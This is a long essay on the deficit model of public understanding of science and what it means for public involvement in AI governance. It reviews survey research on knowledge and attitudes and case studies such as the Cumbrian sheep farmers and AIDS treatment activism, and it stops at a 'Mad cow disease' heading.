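# The deficit model of the public in AI risk communities, and what it costs AI governance

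## What the deficit model claims, and the terms needed to test it

The deficit model is the view that the public disagrees with experts because people lack knowledge or reason poorly, and that information from experts would resolve the disagreement. Scholars of science communication have debated this view since the 1980s, on topics such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and climate change. The debate now includes artificial intelligence, where companies and governments must decide how much say to give ordinary people over a technology that most of them could not explain.

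Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, sum up the deficit model with a phrase from an earlier critic: "To know science is to love it." They acknowledge that greater knowledge often goes with greater support for science, but say that trust and prior commitments often matter more.

The name came from the model's critics. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) traces it to a draft paper for a 1988 workshop by the sociologist Brian Wynne, whose study of Cumbrian sheep farmers became a standard case against the model. Nerlich also found little of the model in the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science, which critics often treat as the founding text. The report called for a better-informed public "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made" but because informed decisions tend to be better than uninformed ones. The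 deficit model is therefore a view that people attribute to others and hardly anyone professes. Anyone who attributes it to a group needs some evidence of what the group believes, and the claim is too vague to check until someone breaks it into parts.

### Four claims

The deficit model's knowledge claim, that lay people know little about the technology, is largely true. In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults, reanalysed in Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. The problem is not that people have never heard of AI. In *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 48% of US adults said they had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26%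 in 2022.

Surveys in which most people got such questions right would count against the knowledge claim, but some questions matter more than others. Someone judging whether a council should use AI to screen benefit applications needs to know that these systems make mistakes, and probably does not need to know what a gradient is. In Mishra's data, 51% knew the more useful fact, that chatbots make things up.

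The persuasion claim is that lay people will come to agree with experts once they are informed. If so, a patient who refuses to let AI read her scans would consent if somebody explained how the software works. The claim would be weakened if informed people still disagreed with experts, or if a briefing moved people further from the experts' view. The survey record is mixed. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, found that knowledge does matter to attitudes. But experts and lay people may also disagree because they care about different things, and more facts need not close that gap. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports a survey in which technical experts gave more priority to AI's benefits, relative to its hazards, than other citizens did.

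AI experts disagree with each other, which complicates the test. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* cites surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 51% of the US public, but only 15% of AI experts, felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If those experts are the standard, information should make people less concerned. Someone who expects AI to escape human control would instead predict that people who understood the technology would be more alarmed. Both are persuasion claims, and they cannot both be right about the same briefing, so researchers need to name their experts in advance for the test to be fair.

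According to the competence claim, lay people cannot weigh risks and benefits well even when they are informed. For example, a group might spend four days studying AI cancer screening and then reject it because of one vivid misdiagnosis, regardless of the figures on lives saved. It would count against the claim if informed groups gave reasons on both sides, changed their views when the evidence changed, and reached conclusions similar to those of a second group that repeated the exercise. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, describes a British survey that offers weak evidence that people can lack formal knowledge and still judge well. Respondents averaged about 11 correct answers out of 20 on a science quiz, and most did badly on direct questions about how scientific inquiry works, yet they had an excellent grasp of the practical logic of drug testing. Medicines are more familiar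 than frontier AI, so people may not judge AI as well.

The competence claim is hard to reconcile with the persuasion claim. As Simis and colleagues point out, people who rely on information to win support assume their audience will process it rationally. If lay people cannot weigh evidence, there is little reason to expect evidence to persuade them. The claims also differ in practice, since someone who accepts the persuasion claim would fund public lectures, while someone who thinks the public incompetent would keep it out of the decision even after the lectures.

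The last claim, the relevance claim, is that lay people know nothing the decision needs. On this view, a claimant whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud has nothing to teach its designers. In this absolute form, the claim is refuted by a single case where lay people supplied something that the experts lacked and the decision depended on. Wynne's sheep farmers are the usual candidate. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) argues more generally that so-called non-experts have knowledge relevant to AI from living with a technology and with the social problem it is supposed to solve. It is less obvious how this applies to the loss of control of a future system, which nobody has lived through.

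### The tactical claim and the AI risk communities

A person can reject all four claims and still want to keep AI risk away from mass audiences for tactical reasons. The tactical claim is that wide publicity would polarise the issue, distort it or speed up a race, however well people reason. For example, an official might think voters are able to weigh the dangers of AI, but still expect a mass campaign to divide them along party lines, or expect publicity about world-changing AI to convince a rival government that it should build it first.

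The tactical claim is about parties, media and rivals, so tests of public reasoning do not settle it. In a national survey, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not yet a polarised issue in the United States, although partisans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Optimists will conclude that publicity has done little harm so far, but those who hold the tactical claim can reply that this lack of polarisation still needs protecting.

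One way to tell the tactical claim from a low opinion of the public is to ask whether someone would also object to thirty citizens studying AI policy for a few days with little press coverage. That exercise poses almost none of the dangers that the tactical claim describes, so someone who objects to it needs another reason. The reason may be money or urgency, but it may also be one of the four deficit claims.

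The distinction matters most for the AI risk communities, the overlapping networks of researchers, funders, online forums and campaigners who worry about catastrophic or existential risk from AI, meaning disasters up to and including human extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* introduces them through the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Parts of these communities have followed an insider strategy, seeking influence through laboratories, officials and experts instead of the wider public. In an interview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a guest of Robert Wiblin's said that much of the AI debate "is really happening in elite circles". People's motives for an insider strategy can't be inferred from the strategy alone. They might adopt it out of contempt for public reasoning, for tactical reasons, or because a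 dozen staff can meet officials more easily than they can reach a whole country.

Showing that AI risk communities hold a deficit model requires evidence about those communities, not just about AI researchers in general. In mid-2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) concluded from the answers that researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public". The researchers also wanted the public involved downstream, once the technology is in use, rather than upstream, where others set its direction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, about 5% named public misunderstanding of AI, and 0.1% named lack of public involvement in governing it. The response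 rate was under 8%, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but most respondents were plainly not from the AI risk communities.

### Facts and trade-offs

Some questions about AI risk are factual, such as how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI system. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants, even if nobody knows it yet. Other questions are about trade-offs, such as how much delay a given cut in that risk is worth, and the answer depends on what people value.

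A made-up case shows how the two fit together. Suppose that a two-year delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. Write Δp for the cut in probability, L for how bad the catastrophe would be, and D for what people give up by waiting, such as later medicines and lost income. If people care only about expected losses, the delay is worth having when

Δp × L > D.

Here Δp is 0.01, so the delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than a hundred times as bad as the wait. Engineers may well have the better estimate of Δp, but nobody learns from technical training how to weigh patients who would die waiting for a new drug against people who might die in a catastrophe.

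Lay people are at an obvious disadvantage on factual questions. Nerlich, who has long studied science communication, admits in *Public engagement with AI*, on the blog Making Science Public, to not following most of what AI researchers write because so much of it is mathematics. But O'Donovan and colleagues object to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely human extinction is, because its designers treated the respondents as having privileged access to the answer. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so experts may have the least advantage over lay people on this question, which is where the AI risk communities most want to rely on expertise.

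People can disagree about a trade-off without anyone being mistaken. The UCL team asked researchers how far an AI system should explain its decisions if doing so makes it less accurate. Earlier surveys had asked the British public the same question. On average the researchers cared less about explanation than the public did, but neither group had a fact wrong. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* gives the example of facial recognition in schools, and calls the choice to deploy it a democratic question rather than an engineering one.

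But even a person with sound values will misjudge the trade-off by their own standards if they wrongly think Δp is zero. Lay judgement on trade-offs should therefore be tested only after people have heard the relevant facts, which an ordinary opinion poll does not provide.

### How mini-publics work

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot or to mirror the population, who study a question and deliberate on it. The idea responds to what Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls "rational ignorance". A single citizen has little influence over policy, so has little reason to read about it or face its trade-offs.

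A citizens' jury often begins with a civic lottery. The organisers post perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to random households, then draw the members from those who accept, balancing the group by characteristics such as age and sex. Česnulaitytė describes the next steps in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a study for the OECD. Members first learn about the question and cross-examine witnesses with different views. They then discuss the options with trained facilitators and write recommendations. A citizens' assembly goes through the same phases at greater length and usually with more people. Its members vote on the final text and often publish a minority report.

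A deliberative poll instead produces two sets of survey answers, one from before deliberation and one from after. Fishkin and Luskin, who developed the method, explain that a random sample answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, talks in small moderated groups, questions competing experts and politicians, and then answers the survey again. The participants do not have to agree on anything.

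| Type | Average members | Average days of meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | Recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Opinions before and after |

These averages come from Česnulaitytė's 2020 data, and the assembly row is based on only six cases. Organisers also use the names loosely, and the OECD study reclassified five self-described assemblies in Britain and Canada as juries.

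The poll is better for testing the persuasion claim, since it measures whether briefing and discussion move people towards the experts. A jury's written reasons are better evidence of competence, and also of relevance if the members raise something the witnesses missed. Stanford describes the changes in a deliberative poll as the conclusions the whole public would reach if it were informed and engaged. That is a strong claim to rest on a before-and-after comparison. News during the same weeks could shift opinion, so the stronger studies also survey a control group that did not deliberate. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing policy may differ from those who decline, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the outcome of the discussion.

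### Legitimacy, and how a low opinion of the public could cost something

Legitimacy is the accepted right of a body to decide. Perceived legitimacy is whether people accept that right, which surveys can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether they ought to accept it, which is a question for theories of democracy. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) appeals to the normative kind when it says that deliberation has long promised legitimacy through reasoned public exchange. A body can have one kind without the other. For example, a popular strongman's AI regulator may have plenty of perceived legitimacy, while a fair citizens' jury does nothing for it if nobody has heard of the jury. Trust is different from both, because a person can distrust a regulator and still accept its right to make the rules.

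Critics who warn that the deficit model harms governance usually have a causal chain in mind. Experts take a dismissive view of the public, so they engage with it less. People who feel shut out become less willing to accept the resulting decisions. Policies then fail, or a later government reverses them.

According to Bauer et al. (2007), the chain starts when decision makers regard the public as ignorant, which gives them grounds to disqualify it from decisions about science. Engagement can decline even when the number of events does not. The OECD cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. Similarly, *AI Literacy* (2026) identifies taking part in governance as the most neglected dimension of existing frameworks for teaching people about AI.

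The later links rest more on warnings than on observed failures. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* connects constituents' sense of being ignored to a legitimacy crisis and to companies losing their social licence, the public's informal permission to operate. Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* predicts that the British government will struggle to carry out its AI plan without broad support. The proposed remedy includes "improving public attitudes", which somewhat resembles the persuasion claim, but the institute also asks for AI systems that deserve trust.

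Each link in this causal chain has rival explanations. Officials may skip consultation because they are short of time or because they hold the tactical claim. People may reject an AI policy because it put them out of work, and would have rejected it however many citizens' juries had been held. Governments also drop policies after elections, lawsuits and lobbying. To show that the deficit model harmed governance, a critic would need a case in which decision makers excluded people because they thought little of their judgement, the exclusion itself lowered acceptance, and the policy was dropped for that reason. A policy that experts made behind closed doors, and that the public then accepted for years, would be evidence against the critic's claim.

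## 1985 to 2019: surveys test whether knowledge brings agreement

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *The Public Understanding of Science – a generation on* that British scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years, especially those whose research had no immediate use. The Royal Society had decided it must act on public ignorance and indifference. Over the next three decades, researchers used surveys to test whether knowledge of science increases public support for it. They found that people who knew more were slightly more supportive on some subjects.

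### The Bodmer report

Bodmer's group hoped that understanding would bring support, and showed this most openly when discussing research funding. The Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science*, usually known as the Bodmer report, cited a 1982 American survey that sorted people by their interest in science and their knowledge of it. Among the top fifth, 49% wanted more federal spending on general scientific research, against 25% of the bottom three-fifths. The group saw this difference as a reason to explain basic research to the public. They also warned that people who hear nothing about the research they pay for are unlikely to worry if a government cuts it.

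This was weak evidence. People reached the top fifth partly because they were interested in science, and people interested in science tend to want more of it, however much they know.

The group were more careful about particular controversies. They wrote that wider understanding of an issue such as nuclear power "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", and they left it to society to decide whether a goal such as new drugs justifies experiments on animals. They were more critical of the public's reasoning about risk, complaining that some people wanted nuclear plants with no risk at all while accepting much lower safety standards in private transport. They attributed much of this to a mistaken belief that science can deliver absolute safety, though they allowed that views about large organisations and personal freedom might also explain it.

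Nerlich was largely right to find little of the deficit model in the report. The commentary *Bodmer 2.0* adds that the report recommended many practical changes in politics, industry and the media. But the argument about funding is still a persuasion claim.

### Measuring science literacy

Bodmer's group noticed that researchers had surveyed attitudes to science far more often than understanding of it, and asked for work on how to measure understanding. According to Gregory on SciDev.Net, the report prompted a national research programme, and a British survey of knowledge and attitudes followed in 1988. *The public understanding of science* (Durant, Evans and Thomas, 1989) presented results in the journal Nature.

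The quiz that Durant and his colleagues helped to develop became the standard measure of science literacy. Interviewers read out statements, and respondents answer "true", "false" or "don't know". Typical items are:

- The centre of the earth is very hot. (True)
- Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. (False)
- All radioactivity is man-made. (False)
- Lasers work by focusing sound waves. (False)

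Surveys measure a person's science literacy by counting correct answers. According to Gregory, the British public did not score well in 1988, but scores depend heavily on which questions are asked. In Northern Ireland, ARK (1998) found that 84% of people knew the centre of the earth is very hot. Other questions were much harder. Dixon's *U.K. View Is 'Sobering'* reported a British survey in which 33% believed that penicillin attacks viruses, and only 36% picked carbohydrates as the body's main source of energy.

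Many scientists disliked the quiz. A writer in the Geological Society's *Delicate exotic fruity* called it a "pub-quiz questionnaire" and thought that many biologists would struggle with the antibiotics question. *Science and the public* lends this complaint some support. It gave the survey to more than 500 scientists, who found the questions problematic, especially in their own fields, and in many cases did not remember the correct answer. If working scientists can fail an item, a lay person who fails it may still be able to judge a policy. The quiz can still roughly separate people who know more science from those who know less, which is enough to test whether knowledge goes with support.

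### A small and uneven link

Evans and Durant (1995), in *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science*, used a survey of more than 2,000 British people to test whether knowledge brings agreement. People who understood more science were slightly more positive about it. But their enthusiasm for science in general was a poor predictor of their views on particular fields. More knowledgeable respondents were less supportive of human embryo research, which many people found morally troubling. They also had more consistent attitudes. Knowledge may therefore help people work out what they think without leading them all to the same view.

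The most thorough test came from Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. They collected the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, dating from 1989 to 2004, and made 499 separate estimates of the link between knowledge and attitudes. Each estimate came from the same equation:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

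The standardised coefficient b₁ is the difference in attitude, in standard deviations, associated with one extra standard deviation of knowledge among people of the same gender, age and education. It averaged 0.08 across all the surveys.

Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Treating b₁ as a correlation, which is roughly right, gives 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% of the variation in attitudes is unrelated to quiz scores after controlling for age, gender and education. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people with above-average knowledge will be more favourable to science than average, compared with about 47 of every 100 with below-average knowledge.

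The average hides large differences between subjects. The figures below come from adding up the coefficients that Allum and colleagues report.

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Size of link | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| General science | GM food | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 | 0.5% |
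| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.1% |

General science knowledge barely predicted whether someone would accept genetically modified (GM) food. Knowledge of genetics was a better predictor, which suggests that relevant facts matter more than a broad scientific education. The slightly negative link for environmental science doesn't necessarily count against the persuasion claim, because these surveys measured how favourable people were to science, and favourable people don't always agree with scientists. For example, one of the sample statements was that modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", which many environmental scientists would reject.

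Allum and colleagues called the relationship "shallow but broad". It varied little between countries and did not depend on the year of the survey. When they added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero, to allow for datasets they might have missed, the average correlation fell only to 0.05. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.08, because short quizzes are unreliable measures, which makes correlations look smaller. Even if it were twice as large, the shared variance would be under 3%.

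They also declined to say what causes the link. Knowledge might make people like science, or people who like science might read more about it. A survey that questions each person once cannot distinguish between these explanations, whereas a deliberative poll at least follows the same people as they learn.

### Climate change: more knowledge, more division

On climate change, better-informed Americans disagreed with each other more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked a representative sample of 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They tested the respondents' science literacy with a standard quiz and their numeracy, meaning their ability to use quantitative information, with fourteen word problems. One of these was the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost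 $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents, though many people say ten.)

If public complacency came from ignorance or poor reasoning, people with higher literacy and numeracy scores should have been more worried. They were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively.

Values mattered far more than science literacy and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues compared "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective provision, with "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike interference with individual choice. On a scale of 0 to 10, the egalitarians rated the risk from climate change at 7.4 on average and the individualists at 3.15. Concern rose slightly with science literacy and numeracy among egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell among individualists (−0.12), so the two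 groups were furthest apart among the people who scored highest. The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way.

Kahan and colleagues suggested that people use their reasoning to stay on good terms with those around them. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends, and the worker's opinion will make no difference to the climate. It therefore makes sense for the worker to be good at finding reasons for doubt. This explanation was provisional and still needed experiments, and the correlations within each group were small. A one-off survey also can't show that learning science made people's views diverge.

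The result counts against the persuasion claim, at least for issues that have already divided people by their values. It is mixed evidence on the competence claim, because these respondents were able to reason, but a public that uses this ability to defend its own side may still make bad collective decisions. Kahan and colleagues concluded that communicators should keep issues from becoming signs of group loyalty, for instance by using messengers from different cultural backgrounds. Someone who holds the tactical claim could cite the study as a reason to keep AI out of partisan argument.

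### GM food: the strongest opponents know least

The deficit model fits attitudes to GM food better. In a Pew Research Center poll, 88% of scientists but only 37% of US lay people thought GM food safe to eat. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 US adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them fifteen true-or-false questions about science. Stronger opponents scored lower on the quiz and rated their understanding higher.

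The link between opposition and low scores was modest, with the published test statistics implying a correlation of about −0.2, or 4% of shared variance. That is several times what Allum and colleagues found for GM food, perhaps because Allum and colleagues' surveys were mostly European and used different questions. The pattern held when Fernbach and colleagues counted only the genetics questions and when they allowed for education, and it also appeared for gene therapy. In separate French and German samples, the strongest opponents again felt they knew more, but the drop in their actual knowledge was too small to be statistically significant. A larger European survey from 2005 did show a significant drop in 20 of 25 countries.

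Fernbach and colleagues ran a follow-up survey to check whether opponents of GM food cared mainly about corporate power or the environment, which would make a genetics quiz less relevant. Of those with concerns, 73% gave food safety or health as their main reason, and extreme opponents were more likely to do so than moderates. Those are largely factual worries, on which scientists had a broad consensus.

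This supports the knowledge claim and part of the persuasion claim. On GM food, the people furthest from the experts knew less, and the facts they lacked were relevant to the reasons they gave. The study doesn't show that teaching them would change their minds. Fernbach and colleagues saw little evidence that educational campaigns shift attitudes to GM food, and suspected that overconfident people are the least willing to learn.

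They found no significant pattern of this kind for climate change, and suggested that party loyalty had outweighed the effect of knowledge. GM food did not divide Americans along party lines. AI currently looks more like GM food, since the Wisconsin survey found no partisan split over AI. If that explanation is correct, information about AI may do more good now than it would after the parties take sides.

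### Why scientists keep the model

British officials had given up on the deficit model long before these later studies. In 2000, the science minister and the head of the Wellcome Trust wrote in the foreword to *Science and the Public*, a report by the Office of Science and Technology and the trust, that most people agreed the model was "less relevant today". A House of Lords committee criticised the model the same year. The Royal Society's 2026 follow-up to the Bodmer report calls that criticism a pivotal moment in the move towards dialogue with the public.

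Many scientists continued to assume that knowledge brings agreement. Simis and colleagues give four reasons. Scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes, and expect others to do the same. Few of them study communication or social science. Many see the public as a group separate from themselves. And the deficit model suits policymakers, because it treats a complicated mix of trust, religion and politics as a problem that schools can fix, and politicians of all parties like education.

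The evidence for the third reason comes from a survey in which Simis and colleagues asked scientists at a large US research university what came to mind when they heard the words "the public". About 75% of the coded comments described the public as some kind of "other", but most of these were neutral or friendly. Only 18% were negative, including one respondent's view that "most people are idiots". Another 12% came from scientists who counted themselves as part of the public. So scientists commonly see non-scientists as different from themselves, but only a minority express contempt for them, at least in a survey.

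Simis and colleagues have weaker evidence on social science. Scientists who thought well of the social sciences were less likely to hold the deficit model about nanotechnology, but the result passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. Scientists' views of the social sciences accounted for 1.4% of the variation, so the link is no stronger than the one between knowledge and general support for science, which critics of the deficit model call weak. Simis and colleagues also admit that making scientists take social science courses in the hope that they will come to value the subject is itself deficit thinking.

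*In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always* (2016) offers a less psychological explanation. It traces the model's survival mainly to the belief that scientific knowledge outranks every other kind. People who believe this tend to see disagreement with scientists as a lack of something. The essay also argues that science communication needs some idea of a deficit, since there would be little point in explaining anything to people who already knew it.

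### AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI

*Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people with less objective knowledge of AI were typically more inclined to use it. Most people expect the opposite. The finding draws on data from several countries and six further studies.

Tully and colleagues put the greater keenness of less knowledgeable people down to a sense of magic, not to a belief that AI was more capable or more ethical. People who don't know how a chatbot works are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, and the awe makes them want to use it. As this account predicts, the link between low knowledge and keenness did not hold in the same way for tasks that seemed to need nothing distinctively human. The researchers concluded that companies might aim their products at people with low AI literacy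 and that explaining AI could make it less appealing.

A company that funds AI education to win customers may therefore be disappointed. The finding is slightly more encouraging for people who worry about AI risk and expect understanding to make the public warier, but it doesn't show that they are right. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, and someone can lose interest in a chatbot without forming any view on extinction or on how governments should regulate AI labs.

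Wariness does not keep rising with expertise. In the Pew surveys, AI experts were much less likely than the public to feel more concerned than excited. This may be because enthusiasts are more likely to choose a career in AI, or because professional knowledge affects people differently from the basic knowledge that a literacy test measures.

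## 1986 to 2004: lay expertise, mad cow disease and GM crops

A science quiz measures how much of the experts' knowledge the public shares. It can't detect what lay people know and experts don't, or show what happens when a government ignores its public. Researchers used case studies, many of them British, to investigate both questions. The best of these refute the relevance claim. They are weaker evidence that a low opinion of the public did political damage, because in each case something else had also gone wrong.

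### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists told farmers the restrictions would last about three weeks. When the three weeks ended, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

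In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne reconstructed the mistake, partly from long interviews with the farmers. Scientists had based the forecast on how caesium behaves in alkaline clay. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants can't take it up, and lambs should lose their contamination once they have eaten the initially contaminated grass. But the Cumbrian fells have acid peat soils, where caesium stays mobile. Roots draw it up into the new grass, and the lambs eat it again. Scientists had studied peaty soils before, but only for physical processes such as erosion. They discovered the mistake over the next two years, as they tried to explain why the sheep were still radioactive.

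At first the ban covered more than 4,000 British farms. In Cumbria it shrank within three months from about 500 farms to 150, which were still restricted when Wynne published the study in 1992. Officials lifted the last controls in Britain in 2012, 26 years after the three-week forecast.

The forecast cost farmers money. The government let them sell contaminated lambs if they marked them first, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Scientists advised waiting because they expected the radioactivity to fall soon. Farmers who took this advice ran short of grazing, then found they had lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

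Officials also gave advice that any hill farmer could have corrected. They suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer told Wynne it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists then tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of sheep. They spread different amounts on fenced plots of hillside and compared the sheep kept there with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later dropped the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

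The bentonite trial refutes the absolute form of the relevance claim, because the experiment depended on something that farmers knew and scientists didn't. But the more serious mistake was about the chemistry of peat, and Wynne doesn't suggest that the farmers knew about that. Some ecologists told him that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, whose advisers thought mostly in terms of physics. If so, officials had listened to the wrong experts, and talking to farmers might not have helped.

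The farmers lost faith in the scientists on other subjects too. Many suspected that the caesium had really come from Sellafield, a nearby coastal nuclear reprocessing plant that had a serious reactor fire in 1957. The scientists told public meetings that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 ruled out Sellafield as the source. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio is about ten to one in old material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh material from Chernobyl. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl, and that the rest included fallout from weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

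The farmers were therefore partly right, though some had odd reasons. One thought that steam from the cooling towers carried radioactivity to the hills. When the interviewers asked why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire, which was reasonable to consider if they could not check the isotope ratios themselves. They had also watched officials take the measurements. One farmer recalled that 13 or 14 sheep had failed a radiation test, and that the official retested them until only three failed.

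It is less clear that the farmers lost trust because scientists ignored what they knew. Wynne also blames the scientists' unqualified promises and their failure to admit mistakes. Scientists who had consulted the farmers but still promised that the restrictions would last only three weeks would have lost credibility too. The interviews took place after all of this had happened, so they cannot separate the causes. Wynne's own explanation is that the farmers felt their social identity as specialists was threatened. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education reviewer doubted that this added much to the plain story of bad advice. The political damage was also limited. The farmers kept their suspicions about Sellafield out of media interviews, partly because their relatives and neighbours worked there.

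### AIDS activists and clinical trials

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who had learned what they knew through their work, American AIDS activists had to study. In the 1980s people with AIDS were dying with few or no treatments available, and government-run trials were often their only way to get a new drug. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists with no scientific credentials gained credibility with the people who ran the trials.

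AIDS activists began by learning the science. In New York, members of the protest group ACT UP studied with Iris Long, a chemist who had joined them, and worked through journal articles and clinical trial protocols. They learned enough to argue with researchers about how to design trials.

Many researchers wanted trials with similar patients who took no other medicines, because this makes a drug's effect easier to see. The activists replied that desperate people would not follow such rules. Patients lied about their medical history to get into trials, took other drugs in secret, and shared pills so that nobody was left with only a placebo. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100. If half of the placebo group get hold of the drug, 30 in 100 of that group will die, and the difference between the groups falls from 20 to 10. Researchers would then need nearly four times as many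 patients to detect the difference reliably. A strict protocol could therefore produce worse data than a looser one that patients were willing to follow.

Researchers and regulators made many concessions. They relaxed the rules on who could enter trials and which other medicines patients could take, recruited more women and members of ethnic minorities, and gave experimental drugs to some people outside the trials. Regulators approved drugs faster, and activists won seats on the committees that planned government research.

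Epstein attributes the AIDS activists' credibility to several tactics. They used the field's technical language, and they represented the patients that trials needed. They combined moral and scientific arguments, for example that excluding women from a trial was unfair and also left doctors guessing how the drug worked in women. They also took sides in an existing dispute among statisticians over whether trials should resemble ordinary medical practice, which gave them allies inside the profession. The activists also protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in 1990, and it is hard to know how far researchers would have listened otherwise.

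*The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Joubert's encyclopedia entry on Epstein's article, credits the activists with helping to reform the trials. But they were not right about everything. They had pushed regulators to approve drugs because they improved blood counts, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that giving the drug AZT to infected people before they had symptoms improved their blood counts but did not help them live longer. Some activists then began to ask for slower approval and larger trials, and others opposed them. Epstein also describes tensions within the movement, because activists who had learned the science drifted away from those who had not.

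This counts against the competence claim, since untrained people mastered a hard subject and some of them changed their minds when the evidence changed. But they were unusually motivated because their lives were at risk, and many were well educated. Thirty people picked by lot to consider a less urgent subject would not put in the same years of work.

### How far lay expertise extends

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made the main objection to drawing large conclusions from such cases. They agreed that people without credentials can have real expertise, but thought their colleagues had become so keen to open technical decisions to more people that they had no account of where to stop. Collins and Evans called this the problem of extension.

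Collins and Evans proposed letting people take part in technical decisions according to what they know, with or without a certificate. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to do useful work in a field, and interactional expertise is enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who do that work. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep. A Londoner who had never kept sheep had neither kind, and the farmers' success did not qualify the Londoner to take part. Collins and Evans therefore disliked the phrase "lay expertise", since the farmers were specialists without the title. They wanted to keep the political right to a say, which the Londoner still had, separate from the right to help settle a technical question.

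Wynne (2008) lists Collins and Evans among several critics who had misread the earlier work. Wynne replies that they assume a dispute is about who has the knowledge, when it may be about people's concerns and what the issue means to them. For example, officials might ask whether a genetically modified crop is safe to eat, while objectors want to know who will own the seeds, or who will be responsible if something unexpected happens. Objectors don't need training in genetics to point out that officials haven't addressed their questions.

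Collins and Evans are persuasive on factual matters, such as how likely a crop is to cross with its wild relatives, and Wynne is persuasive on trade-offs and on which questions to ask. They still disagree about who decides which kind of question is at stake, and some questions are hard to classify. How much evidence of safety is enough, for instance, depends partly on statistics and partly on how much risk people will accept.

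The farmers' kind of expertise applies to AI systems already in use. A nurse who uses an AI triage tool may know that colleagues have learned to ignore its alerts, and a benefits claimant may know that the form has no box for an irregular income. Developers need this information and may have no other way to get it.

Nobody has comparable experience of future AI systems, though lay people can still study the subject, as the AIDS activists did. Experts' knowledge of current systems may not apply to future ones either. The caesium forecast failed because scientists applied a model from soils they had tested to a soil they hadn't, and researchers could make a similar mistake if they used tests of today's AI systems to predict much more capable ones. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't make lay forecasts better. Wynne's reply applies more easily to AI, since people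 can have a reasonable view about which risks are worth taking without having experienced a system that poses them.

### Mad cow disease

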